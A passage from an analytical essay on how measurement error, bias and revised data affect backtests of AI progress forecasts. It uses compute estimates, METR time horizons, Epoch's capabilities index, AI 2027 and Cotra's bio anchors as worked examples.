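Attenuation can also affect links between versions of a test. Costa compared seven systems' time horizons on METR's old and new task suites and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a doubling time of 6 months on the old suite would become 5 months on the new one. Costa used ordinary least squares, and acknowledges that it doesn't fully model errors in both variables. Independent errors in the old horizons would have made the slope too shallow. But the two suites share tasks, and an error that raises a system's horizon on both would raise the slope, so the net effect is unclear.

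### When bias reverses a ranking

Random error in the observed values doesn't change the expected ranking of models by squared error, but bias can reverse it. Suppose that training compute really grew by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, or 4.5-fold, and that one model forecast 0.60 and another 0.75. The first forecast is closer to the truth, but if bias raised the observed value to 0.70, the second would score better.

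| | Forecast of 0.60 | Forecast of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the true growth, 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gap from the recorded growth, 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The forecast of 0.60 is twice as close to the truth as the other forecast, but the data make it look far worse. A small bias is enough to cause this. An error of 0.08 a year adds up to 0.24 over three years, which makes the last records only 1.7 times too high relative to the first. Even if they were only 1.2 times too high, the two forecasts would look equally accurate, because the recorded growth would be halfway between them.

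Drift of this size could easily happen. If analysts assumed 40% utilisation throughout while the true figure fell from 40% to 23%, their estimates would drift upwards by a factor of 1.7. Utilisation could fall as developers spend more of their chip time on reinforcement learning.

Bias doesn't always reverse a ranking. If reinforcement learning grew from almost nothing to match pretraining over three years, leaving it out would lower the recorded growth to 0.55 a year. The better forecast would still rank first, but it would look four times as accurate as the other instead of twice as accurate.

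Choosing a different source for the observed value can also reverse a ranking of forecasts. For GPT-4.5, a forecast of 10^26 FLOP is closer than a forecast of 3 × 10^26 to the value in Epoch AI's list (6.4 × 10^25), but farther from the hardware estimate (about 2.6 × 10^26). Weather researchers also choose between observational datasets, and Ramon and co-authors measured the error that comes from choosing one arbitrarily to check seasonal forecasts.

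### Good intervals that look overconfident

Many progress models predict a range instead of a single value. Even if a model's ranges are well calibrated, meaning they contain the true values as often as they should, they will contain the recorded values less often, because each record has its own error.

Let s be the standard deviation of the true value around the forecast. A 90% interval extends 1.645 × s either way. If the recorded values also contain an independent error with standard deviation s, their standard deviation around the forecast is √2 × s, or about 1.41 × s. The interval then extends only 1.163 of these larger standard deviations either way, so it contains about 76% of the recorded values instead of 90%.

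Less reliable records lower the coverage further. The next table applies to a well-calibrated forecast whose 90% interval extends a factor of 3 either way.

| Class of record | Recorded values inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Exact | 90% |
| Confident | 76% |
| Likely | 52% |
| Speculative | 38% |

With Likely records, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect only half the outcomes to fall inside their 90% intervals. An analyst who saw that result would normally call the forecaster badly overconfident. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, show the same effect in simulated data, where a perfect forecast looks too narrow when compared with noisy observations. They also point out that observation error can matter more for short-range forecasts, because those forecasts have smaller errors. A one-year compute forecast is therefore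 harder to check fairly than a ten-year one.

A forecast avoids this problem if its interval's width was set from the scatter of past records, because that scatter already includes measurement error. If the new records are equally noisy, a 90% interval will contain about 90% of them, although it will be wider than it needs to be for the true values.

Analysts can make a fairer comparison by widening the forecast to include the record's error. In the example with equal errors, the interval would extend 2.33 × s instead of 1.645 × s, and coverage would return to 90%. A talk at a verification workshop, ECMWF (2007), contrasts this approach with deconvolution, which tries to remove the error from the observation. It concludes that the difference is unimportant for checking whether forecasts have the right spread, but matters for yes-or-no outcomes.

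Suppose a model predicts with certainty that a training run took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and so gives a 100% probability that the run exceeded 10^26. Adding the error of a record labeled Likely to the forecast would lower that probability to 69%. If the run was actually below 10^26, scoring the widened forecast would penalize the model far too little.

### Fourfold or fivefold growth?

Suppose that two progress models start from the same training compute. One predicts that it will grow fivefold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's data since 2020, and the other predicts fourfold growth. These rates are 0.699 and 0.602 orders of magnitude a year, so a backtest over three years would have to detect a difference of 0.29 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.95. The error in a single record in Epoch AI's best class has a standard deviation of the same size.

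An analyst can use many records by fitting a straight line to log compute over time. The standard error of the fitted growth rate is:

standard error = σ ÷ √(n × variance of the dates)

Here σ is the standard deviation of each record's error and n is the number of records. For dates spread evenly over three years, the variance is 3² ÷ 12, or 0.75. Requiring the gap of 0.097 to equal two standard errors gives:

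n = (2σ)² ÷ (0.097² × 0.75)

The table below shows the results for Epoch AI's three classes. Each of the last two columns changes one assumption. One doubles the length of the backtest, and the other gives the models' true compute a standard deviation of 0.3 around the trend.

| Class of record | σ | Records needed over three years | Over six years | Over three years, with real scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
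| Confident | 0.29 | about 50 | 12 | 100 |
| Likely | 0.61 | about 210 | 52 | 260 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | about 470 | 117 | 520 |

The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, that they are independent, and that Epoch AI's intervals are the right width. Except in the last column, it also assumes that true compute follows the trend exactly. Two standard errors is a modest standard, since with this many records an analyst who picked the forecast closer to the fitted rate would be right 84% of the time. To have an 80% chance that the fitted rate is at least two standard errors from the wrong forecast, the analyst would need about twice as many records.

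Few backtests of frontier compute could meet these requirements. An analyst who used the five largest training runs from each of three years would have 15 records. With fitted growth of 4.5-fold a year, the 95% interval would run from about 3-fold to nearly 7-fold if all the records were rated Confident, and from 1.3-fold to 15-fold if all were rated Speculative. The analyst could add hundreds of smaller models, but their growth rate might differ from that of the largest runs.

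A longer backtest needs fewer records to tell the forecasts apart, because the forecasts diverge over time while the errors stay the same size. Doubling the period to six years cuts the required number to a quarter. This holds only if growth stays steady throughout and older and newer records use the same definition of training compute.

The analyst could instead compare the forecasts with the level of compute at the end of the third year. If everyone agreed on the starting level, about 4 Confident, 17 Likely or 39 Speculative records at that date would separate the forecasts by two standard errors. But a constant bias shifts the level, even though it has no effect on a fitted growth rate. Assuming 50% utilisation instead of 30% adds 0.22 to every record, which is three-quarters of the gap between the forecasts. The starting level is usually an estimate too.

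In both tests, a drifting bias leaves an error that more records can't remove. Suppose the analyst thinks the bias may drift in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.05 a year, or a factor of 1.4 over three years. The standard error of the growth rate then can't fall below 0.05, however many records there are. Since the forecasts differ by only 0.097, they would always be less than two standard errors apart.

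Independence is also doubtful when most of the evidence comes from one source. In Costa's audit, 52 of 71 substantive quantitative results (73.2%) came from METR's time horizon programme. Costa calculates that this concentration is equivalent to 1.85 equally represented sources, and warns that shared tasks and methods can produce correlated errors. The compute values in the same audit came mainly from Epoch AI and a related series. A backtest could therefore contain hundreds of records and still depend on one organisation's assumptions about utilisation.

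### Scores that keep the right order

Some alternatives to squared error can rank forecasts in the wrong order even when the records have no bias. Finance researchers have studied this problem because they forecast the variance of an investment's returns, which nobody can observe directly. They often check forecasts against the square of the day's return, a noisy substitute that is correct on average.

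Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, calls a score robust if the expected ranking of any two forecasts is the same whether they are scored against the truth or an unbiased substitute for it. Of nine common scores, only squared error and QLIKE, a score based on the ratio of the outcome to the forecast, were robust. The final version, Patton (2011) in the *Journal of Econometrics*, derives the conditions a score must meet to be robust.

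The other seven scores can favour a wrong forecast over one that is exactly right. If returns follow a bell curve, the forecast with the best expected score ranges from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it, depending on which of the nine scores is used. One of the seven takes the square roots of the forecast and the outcome before comparing them, which makes extreme days less influential. Its best-scoring forecast is 0.64 times the true variance. Better data reduce this error, and the figure rose to 0.99 when Patton used returns from every five minutes instead of one daily return.

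The square-root score fails because an estimate that is unbiased on one scale is usually biased on another. Training compute has the same problem. If errors are symmetric on the log scale, a record is as likely to be 10 times too high as 10 times too low. The overestimate is a much larger error in FLOP, so the records are too high on average. If the errors also follow a bell curve on the log scale, the average record is 1.25 times the true value in the Confident class, 2.7 times in the Likely class and 8.8 times in the Speculative class. Squared error in FLOP would therefore favor forecasts that were too high, while squared error on the log scale would not.

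Scoring by absolute error, the size of the gap between forecast and observed value, can reverse a ranking even on the log scale. Suppose forecaster A is always off by 0.3, while forecaster B is exactly right three times out of four and off by 1.0 the rest of the time.

| Average absolute error | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Against the true values | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Against Likely records | 0.54 | 0.62 |

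B scores better than the other model against the true values but worse against the recorded ones. Noise in the records hides much of the difference between an exact forecast and one that is off by 0.3, but less of the difference between an exact forecast and one that is off by 1.0. B therefore loses most of the credit for its exact forecasts, while its large misses still count against it.

Squared error would rank A higher in both cases, because it penalises large misses more. So a robust score preserves its own ranking of the forecasts, but another score may rank them differently. Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, make this objection to using only robust scores, and show that two of them can disagree completely. Patton found a milder disagreement when comparing two forecasts of the variance of IBM's share returns. QLIKE scored one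 better, by a statistically significant margin in most tests, while squared error scored the other slightly better. Analysts still have to decide which mistakes matter most to the people who will use the forecast.

Robust scores also need unbiased data. Nagata and Oya (2012), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, note that realised variance, the substitute for true variance that researchers calculate from intraday returns, may be biased. Training compute records may be biased too. In the example with recorded growth of 0.73, the wrong forecast scores better on squared error because the data have drifted, and switching to another robust score wouldn't help.

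### Subtracting the noise

A robust score ranks forecasts correctly on average but still makes each one look worse than it is. An analyst who knows the variance of the random error can correct for this by subtracting it from the average squared error. In the earlier example, a model with a true RMSE of 0.2 had an expected RMSE of 0.64 against Likely records. Squaring 0.64 gives about 0.41, subtracting the records' error variance of 0.37 leaves 0.04, and the square root of 0.04 is the true RMSE of 0.2.

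When forecasts give a whole probability distribution, their scores need a correction that also affects how the forecasts rank. Forecasters usually judge them with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true distribution of the outcome. Ferro points out that when the observed outcomes contain errors, these rules reward good forecasts of the observations rather than of the true values. On average, Ferro's error-corrected scores equal the scores the forecasts would get against the true values.

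Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, write out the correction for the logarithmic score. For a bell-curve forecast with centre m and standard deviation s, a recorded value y and a record error of variance ω², the corrected score is, apart from a constant:

score = ln(s) + ((y − m)² − ω²) ÷ (2s²)

Lower scores are better, and setting ω² to zero gives the ordinary score. The next table compares two forecasters whose forecasts have the right centre. The true values have a standard deviation of 0.3 around that centre, and the records are labelled Likely.

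| Stated standard deviation | Ordinary score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (right for the true values) | 1.35 | −0.70 |
| 0.68 (right for the records) | 0.11 | −0.29 |

The wider forecast gets a much better ordinary score than the accurate one, although it shows more than twice the real uncertainty about compute. The accurate forecast does better when the corrected score is used.

The correction works only on average. A single forecast that is 0.2 away from a Likely record gets a corrected squared error of 0.04 − 0.37, or −0.33, which is meaningless by itself. The correction also requires knowing the size of the error in the records. If their true standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 0.61, a model with a true RMSE of 0.2 would get an average corrected squared error of −0.08. A negative average over many records is a sign that the analyst has assumed too much error in them, and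 Epoch AI's classes are coarse enough for that to happen.

As an alternative to Ferro's correction, Naveau and Bessac propose scoring a forecast against all the true values that are plausible given the record. Their score has the same average as Ferro's but varies less. If the record's error is as large as the natural spread of the true values, and the forecast is centred correctly, Ferro's corrected score has 16 times the variance of theirs.

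The alternative needs more information, because the analyst must know before seeing the record how the true values are distributed. Suppose that similar models usually take about 10^25 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, and a Likely record shows 10^26. The method gives the record 40% of the weight and centres the plausible values on 10^25.4, or 2.5 × 10^25. If the analyst took the usual value of 10^25 from an existing compute trend, the method would pull the outcome towards that trend and favour any progress model that agreed with it.

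## Have uncertain data changed the verdict on real forecasts?

Changing the observed value usually changes how wrong a forecast looks, but less often changes whether it looks too fast or too slow. The verdict is most likely to change when a result is close to a threshold or when two sides use the same name for different quantities.

### The forecast Costa abandoned

Costa planned to forecast when AI would reach certain capability milestones, but instead audited why the public data could not support the forecast. The audit, a single-author preprint that uses evidence up to 12 August 2026, covers 62 systems and 144 dated events: 62 model releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 others, such as corrections and changes of method. Costa wanted to relate capability to training compute, but only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

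More precise figures for those seven would not change the verdict. Costa lists four systems that the sample leaves out, and even if all four had both values, the total would be eleven. If every developer of a closed model disclosed its training compute, the total would be 26, the number of systems in the sample that METR had measured. All 26 are closed, so nobody could check whether the same relationship holds for open models. But the audit uses only public evidence, and companies with fuller internal records may be able to make forecasts that outsiders can't.

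Costa's finding that 73% of the quantitative results came from METR depends on how he counted. METR gave each of 26 systems one horizon at 50% success and another at 80%, which accounts for the 52 results Costa attributes to it. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve. Counting each system once still leaves METR with a majority, 26 of 45 results (58%), but the results are then as concentrated as if they came from about 2.9 equally represented sources, rather than 1.85.

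The link between METR's old and new task suites is less certain. A slope of 1 would mean the new suite lengthened every horizon by the same proportion. Costa estimates a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval that starts at 1.021 and so only just excludes 1. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. With seven systems, the test had a 63% chance of detecting a slope as large as the one Costa found, and tests with so little power tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Across the interval, a doubling time of six months on the old suite becomes 4.3 to 5.9 months on the new one. Costa calculates that detecting a slope of 1.10 would take about 31 systems. METR retested 14 models, twice as many as Costa compared, so existing data could give a firmer answer.

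The result of another of Costa's comparisons depends on the scale used. He compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Measured in log odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), the slope was 0.976, so the new test seemed to lower every model's score by about the same amount. In percentage points, the same scores gave a slope of 1.312, which would make progress look faster on the new test.

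### Cotra's biological anchors

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast with getting spending on AI and the falling price of compute roughly right. It attributes the forecast's late date, in the 2050s, mainly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given performance would fall by a factor of 1.3 a year, but the observed factor was 3.0.

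John Crox took that observed value from Epoch AI when he graded Tom Davidson's later version of the model in 2025. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures gave 10.7-fold.

Cotra based her rate on little data. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, had halved every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold fall each year. Cotra chose a slower rate because she expected progress towards transformative AI to be harder than progress on a narrow test. On a log scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between her 1.3 and 3.0, and the other 70% came from the data. AlexNet's performance was an easy target, and Astral Codex Ten cites later research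 in which measured algorithmic progress varied tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

The figure of 3.0 is uncertain. The table shows how other estimates would change a forecast date, using Astral Codex Ten's figure that effective compute still had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude as of 2020. The calculation assumes constant growth, so it is much simpler than Cotra's model.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Year reached, if compute grows 3.6-fold a year | Year reached, if 5-fold |
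|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 2038 | 2035 |
| 3-fold (used by Crox) | 2032 | 2030 |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2029 | 2028 |
| 20-fold (catch-up progress) | 2026 | 2026 |

Uncertain data haven't changed the verdict that Cotra's rate was too low, because every central estimate is at least twice as high. The range in *Rosetta Stone*, from 1 to 50, doesn't quite rule her rate out. The size of her error is much less certain. Over six years, she underestimated the gain from algorithms by a factor of 150 if the true rate was threefold a year, and by nearly 10,000 if it was sixfold. The 20-fold catch-up rate probably doesn't belong in a forecast of the frontier.

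The favourable half of the verdict is weaker than it looks. Cotra forecast total growth of 3.6-fold a year, with 1.3-fold from algorithms, which implies that she expected training compute to grow 2.8-fold a year. Crox's observed value was 3.6-fold, which makes her compute forecast about 5 times too low after six years. Epoch AI has since reported fivefold growth, which would make it about 35 times too low and raise compute's share of the error in her growth rate from a quarter to about 40%. Part of the shortfall comes from longer training runs, which Cotra left out, so her rates for spending and prices could still have been close.

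The date has not been observed yet. Astral Codex Ten considers the 2050s implausible partly because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but those forecasts are opinions. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030, which is also a forecast. Cotra's model treated algorithmic efficiency and compute prices as single values, which Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised. Partly because of those single values, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

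### Three grades for AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. When the group graded its scenario, it estimated real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later at about 75%, and then at 70% to 90%. All three estimates are slower than the scenario, but they imply different dates. An event the scenario placed two years after publication would take 37 months at 65% of the pace and 27 months at 90%.

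A grade can rise because AI caught up with the forecast, because someone revised the data, or because the graders changed their method. The percentages alone can't show which happened, but figures for two of the scenario's measures show how much each cause could affect a grade.

*tdko's Shortform* compared the scenario with METR's results in August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5. The scenario's curve reached an 80% time horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, up from 20 for o3. tdko called this strong evidence against the curve. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was still at about 70 minutes, but Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. If progress from o3's level to 4 hours took 11 months instead of the predicted 8 or 9, it ran at about three-quarters of the scenario's pace. The curve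 still appears too fast, but by far less than it did in August.

Revised data can change the measured pace of progress just as much. o3 and GPT-5 came out just under four months apart. The paper by Kwa and colleagues puts o3's 50% horizon at about 110 minutes, but tdko gives 92. For GPT-5, tdko gives 137 minutes, while Lee gives 3 hours in April 2026, after METR had changed its task suite.

| o3 (minutes) | GPT-5 (minutes) | Implied doubling time |
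|---|---|---|
| 110 | 137 | 12 months |
| 92 | 137 | 6 months |
| 92 | 180 | 4 months |

Only the middle row uses values from the same source. GPT-5's figure changed from 137 to 180 minutes, or 0.39 of a doubling. The scenario's curve had risen from 20 minutes to 4 hours, or 3.6 doublings. If the 80% horizons changed in the same proportion as GPT-5's figure, comparing an old starting value with a new final one would add 11 percentage points to the grade, about as much as the rise from 65% to 75%.

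By contrast, a real improvement of that size would require a burst of fast progress. If the first grade covered nine months and the second twelve, progress in the last three months would have had to run at 105% of the scenario's pace.

The grade also depends on which measures are included. According to tdko, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 64% when the scenario was published and 75% with GPT-5, but the scenario predicted 85% by the end of August. That is 52% of the predicted pace. If graders averaged this with, say, 78% for time horizons, they would get 65%. Dropping the benchmark, as OpenAI did after its audit, would raise the grade to 78% with no change in actual AI progress.

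The coding prediction failed as written, but it may have been right about models' ability. OpenAI's audit implied that honest solutions could score at most 83.6%, so models could reach the predicted 85% only by passing some faulty problems. GPT-5 solved 90% of the sound problems if it passed none of the faulty ones, and 82% if it passed 31 of them, as GPT-5.2 later did. Its score on the sound problems may therefore have been above or below the 85% target.

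Some measures put *AI 2027* far outside the range of 70% to 90%. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which the blogger Zvi considers several months ahead of the scenario. Naam argues that the scenario overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

### Which models show an acceleration?

Zvi accepts that the released models alone can be read as showing steady growth with a single jump at Mythos. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models, which raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, rule out this reading.

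Naam replies that much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with other companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, because spending also covers staff and experiments.

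Whether to include unreleased models depends on the forecast. Forecasts of what customers can buy should leave them out, but forecasts of what AI can contribute inside a laboratory need them. Analysts who combine released and unreleased models must also date them consistently. Suppose capability rises steadily by 14 points a year, but an analyst dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, two months before release. Growth over the last year would look 17% faster than it was. By comparison, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is only 12%. METR could avoid this dating mistake because it had access to internal records, but outsiders have much less information.

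Anthropic published its capability scores in a chart without the numbers, so AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* extracted them from the chart. Anthropic built its index by adding hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, to Epoch AI's method. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but Naam disputes this projection.

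### METR's tests and OpenAI's office

Naam compares time horizons projected from the ECI with records of research work at OpenAI and Google. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The projected horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Error in the ECI can't explain a gap that large. In METR's sample, a gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. To produce a factor of 33, an ECI score would have to be about 25 points too high, but the 90% intervals for leading models in September were only about 6 points wide.

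Much of the gap probably arises because the two sides define the length of a task differently. METR uses the time that a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If experts are ten times as fast, the remaining gap is a factor of 3.3 to 4.1, or seven to eight months of progress at four months per doubling. METR's tasks also differ from office work in ways that Witkin quotes from METR's paper: software scores them automatically, they involve no other agents, and few require a model to use a limited resource efficiently. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* had expected a gap between benchmark times and real ones.

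The two sets of horizons can therefore both be right, but about different kinds of work. Naam's conclusion that METR's figures overstate what AI can do in a company today holds under any plausible error in the data. His conclusion about growth is less certain because it depends on the success rate. The same rough curves can be used to extend OpenAI's results for its two groups of longer tasks (two to four hours and four to eight hours) to both success rates.

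| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data support METR's trend at 50% and Naam's slow growth at 80%. The curve became flatter between March and October, so agents improved more on long tasks than the 80% horizon shows. But the 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than two hours. If the October success rate on tasks of two to four hours had been 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes, and at 44% it would be 9 minutes. Naam's figure of 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment for impossible tasks and faulty tools, so its agreement with the table is partly luck.

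In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR and the ECI as evidence of very short timelines. The chart is a good answer to anyone who reads METR's horizons as the length of job an office can hand over to AI, but it is a weaker answer on timelines because they depend on the growth rate.

### The highest ECI score of 2026

Some forecasters write rules in advance for data that may change. One example is *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on outcomes and the prices give odds. The question resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI changes its method, scale or benchmarks, the judge, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, will use the latest official scores. If the meaning of the scores changes, he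 may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous.

The odds moved upwards between March and April 2026, when Manifold showed a higher chance of scores above 175.

| Highest ECI in 2026 | Odds in March | Odds in April |
|---|---|---|
| Below 165 | 17% | 10% |
| 165 to 170 | 21% | 18% |
| 170 to 175 | 29% | 28% |
| 175 to 180 | 19% | 26% |
| 180 or more | 14% | 19% |

Two reports in *The Epoch Brief* gave scores from before and after Epoch AI switched to its Bayesian method on 4 November. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a score of 166 for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing first place. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Because the method changed, the two announcements alone don't show how much of the rise came from the new model, but comparing Fable 5.1 and Fable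 5.2 under the same method would.

The switch probably doesn't make the question ambiguous. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and the question's rules mention 37, but the index still measures a general capability inferred from many benchmarks.

A score of 174 falls in the 170-to-175 band, one point below the next band. The uncertainty interval around the score doesn't affect the result, because the question concerns the number Epoch AI reports and not the model's true capability. A revision to the score could affect it, even if nobody released another model. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that ECI values are meaningful only when compared between models. Since the scale fixes GPT-5 at 150, Fable 5.2's score means that it is 24 points ahead of GPT-5, where each point is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If new benchmark results shrank the estimate of that gap by 4%, the lead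 would become 25 points and the record would move into the higher band.

The index counts perfect scores as 99.9%, which could also matter. Tim H (2026) objects to this detail of the new method in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Epoch AI assumes that a model's scores vary around their expected value according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 but excludes 0 and 1 themselves.

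Epoch AI's choice to record perfect scores as 99.9% is somewhat arbitrary, and the curve is very sensitive near its end. On a benchmark where scores near 50% have a standard deviation of 10 points, recording a perfect score as 99.99% instead would make the result favour an expected score of 99% over one of 95% nine times more strongly. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, those two expected scores are 8 ECI points apart. The effect on the whole index would be smaller because a model's other results also count, but the strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

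The rules also let Lifland adjust or disqualify scores if contamination raised them substantially, exclude runs that cost more than paying a person to do the same work, and include a model released in 2026 but tested after the year ends. Revising the record from 174 to 175 would change which forecast looks better. If it stays at 174, the March odds were slightly better than the April odds, at 29% against 28%, but April's were clearly better if it reaches 175, at 26% against 19%.

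## How can a backtest allow for uncertain data?

If Epoch AI revises its record ECI score by a single point, that could change which set of odds is the better forecast. Economists have faced this problem for decades because governments keep revising their economic growth figures long after first publishing them.

### Recording what was known and when

In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, Croushore and Stark (2001) call the data that people had on a particular date a "vintage". They collected the US economic data available in the middle of every quarter from November 1965. In a vintage table, each column is a vintage and each row is a period, so a row shows how the figure for one period changed.

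The changes can be large. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) tracks successive estimates of US economic growth for the first quarter of 1977. The first estimate was 5.2%. It rose to 9.6% after a revision in late 1980, dropped to 5.6% by early 1986 and stood at 5.0% in 2000. A forecast of 5% would have looked more accurate than a forecast of 9% in 1977 and 2000, but much less accurate in 1981.

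Revised data can also make a forecasting method look more accurate than it was. The US Commerce Department published an index of leading indicators to give early warning of recessions. *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) compares two vintages of the index. A recession began in November 1973, but the September 1974 vintage showed no sign of one. The department later changed how it built the index, and the December 1989 vintage predicts that recession well. Anyone who tested the index only on the later vintage would have wrongly concluded that it gave early warning of the recession.

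A backtest requires the analyst to choose which vintage of the data to use for the inputs and which to use for the outcome. The inputs should be the data available at the time of the forecast, because revisions can change the numbers that go into a model, the coefficients fitted to them and even the form of model that fits best. For the outcome, the analyst should name a release in advance, such as the value published one year after the event.

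Economists don't agree on which data release to treat as the truth. In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2025) argues that there is no right answer, because agencies may revise data forever, and notes that researchers seldom check whether another choice would change their results. The choice mattered when Croushore tried to improve forecasts of US corporate profits as a share of GDP, because the improvement was significant only for forecasts of the most recent vintage.

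Later releases of a statistic draw on more complete information, but they may also use new definitions. In October 1999 the US government began to count business software as investment, in a revision that raised measured growth over the previous two decades. A forecaster in 1990 could not have allowed for this change, so an earlier release would be a fairer test of the forecast.

METR's time horizons have vintages too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives values for the same models on its old and new task suites.

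| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite, January 2026 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. But the most recent increase, from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, shrank from a factor of 2.1 on the old suite to 1.5 on the new one. A forecast that Opus 4.5 would at least double GPT-5's horizon was therefore right on the old suite but wrong on the new one.

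This comparison is possible because METR keeps both versions in its public data repository. If a publisher overwrites old values, forecasters have to save dated copies themselves. But comparing vintages reveals only errors that somebody later corrected. A guess about a closed model's training compute may stay unchanged for years because nobody has learned anything new.

### Treating the true value as unknown

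An analyst can also build the error into the statistical model. A hierarchical model does this in layers. For training compute on the log10 scale, a short version has three:

expected value = a + b × release date

true value = expected value + real scatter

observed value = true value + measurement error

The first line is the trend, with growth rate b. The second allows for companies that actually used more or less compute than the trend predicts, with standard deviation τ. The third gives each record its own error, with a standard deviation σ that depends on the record's confidence class. The analyst fits all three together and gets a range for the growth rate and for each system's true compute.

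The trend estimate weights each record by 1 ÷ (τ² + σ²), so less certain records still contribute but count for less. If τ is 0.3, one of Epoch AI's Likely records counts 38% as much as a Confident one, and a Speculative record counts 19% as much.

To compare two progress models, the analyst replaces the trend with each model's forecast and calculates how probable the records are under each. Suppose one model predicts 25.5 for a system, another predicts 25.0, and the database gives 25.5. With τ at 0.3, a Confident record favours the first model by 2 to 1, a Likely record by 1.3 to 1, and a Speculative record by only 1.1 to 1. The ratios from different records can be multiplied together if the records' errors are independent.

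An error can affect all of one organisation's estimates, for example if it assumed the wrong utilisation. The analyst can allow for such shared errors by adding a term for each source to the model. The analyst can estimate the size of that term from the records only if a second source has measured some of the same systems. Otherwise the analyst has to assume a size, and the result depends on that assumption.

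Deming regression is a simpler method for a straight line with errors in both variables. Ordinary least squares attributes every gap between a point and the line to the vertical variable, which is why errors in compute make a fitted slope too shallow. Deming regression splits each gap between the two variables according to the size of their errors:

slope = (Syy − δSxx + √((Syy − δSxx)² + 4δSxy²)) ÷ (2Sxy)

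Sxx and Syy are the variances of the recorded values, Sxy is their covariance, and δ is the error variance of y divided by that of x.

The next table applies it to an earlier case, in which benchmark scores really rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. True compute has a standard deviation of 0.5, the compute records are labeled Likely, and errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points.

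| Method | Fitted slope (points per tenfold increase) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 4.0 |
| Deming, with the right error sizes | 10.0 |
| Deming, treating the records as Confident | 5.7 |
| Deming, if models with equal compute also differ by 5 points | 18.9 |

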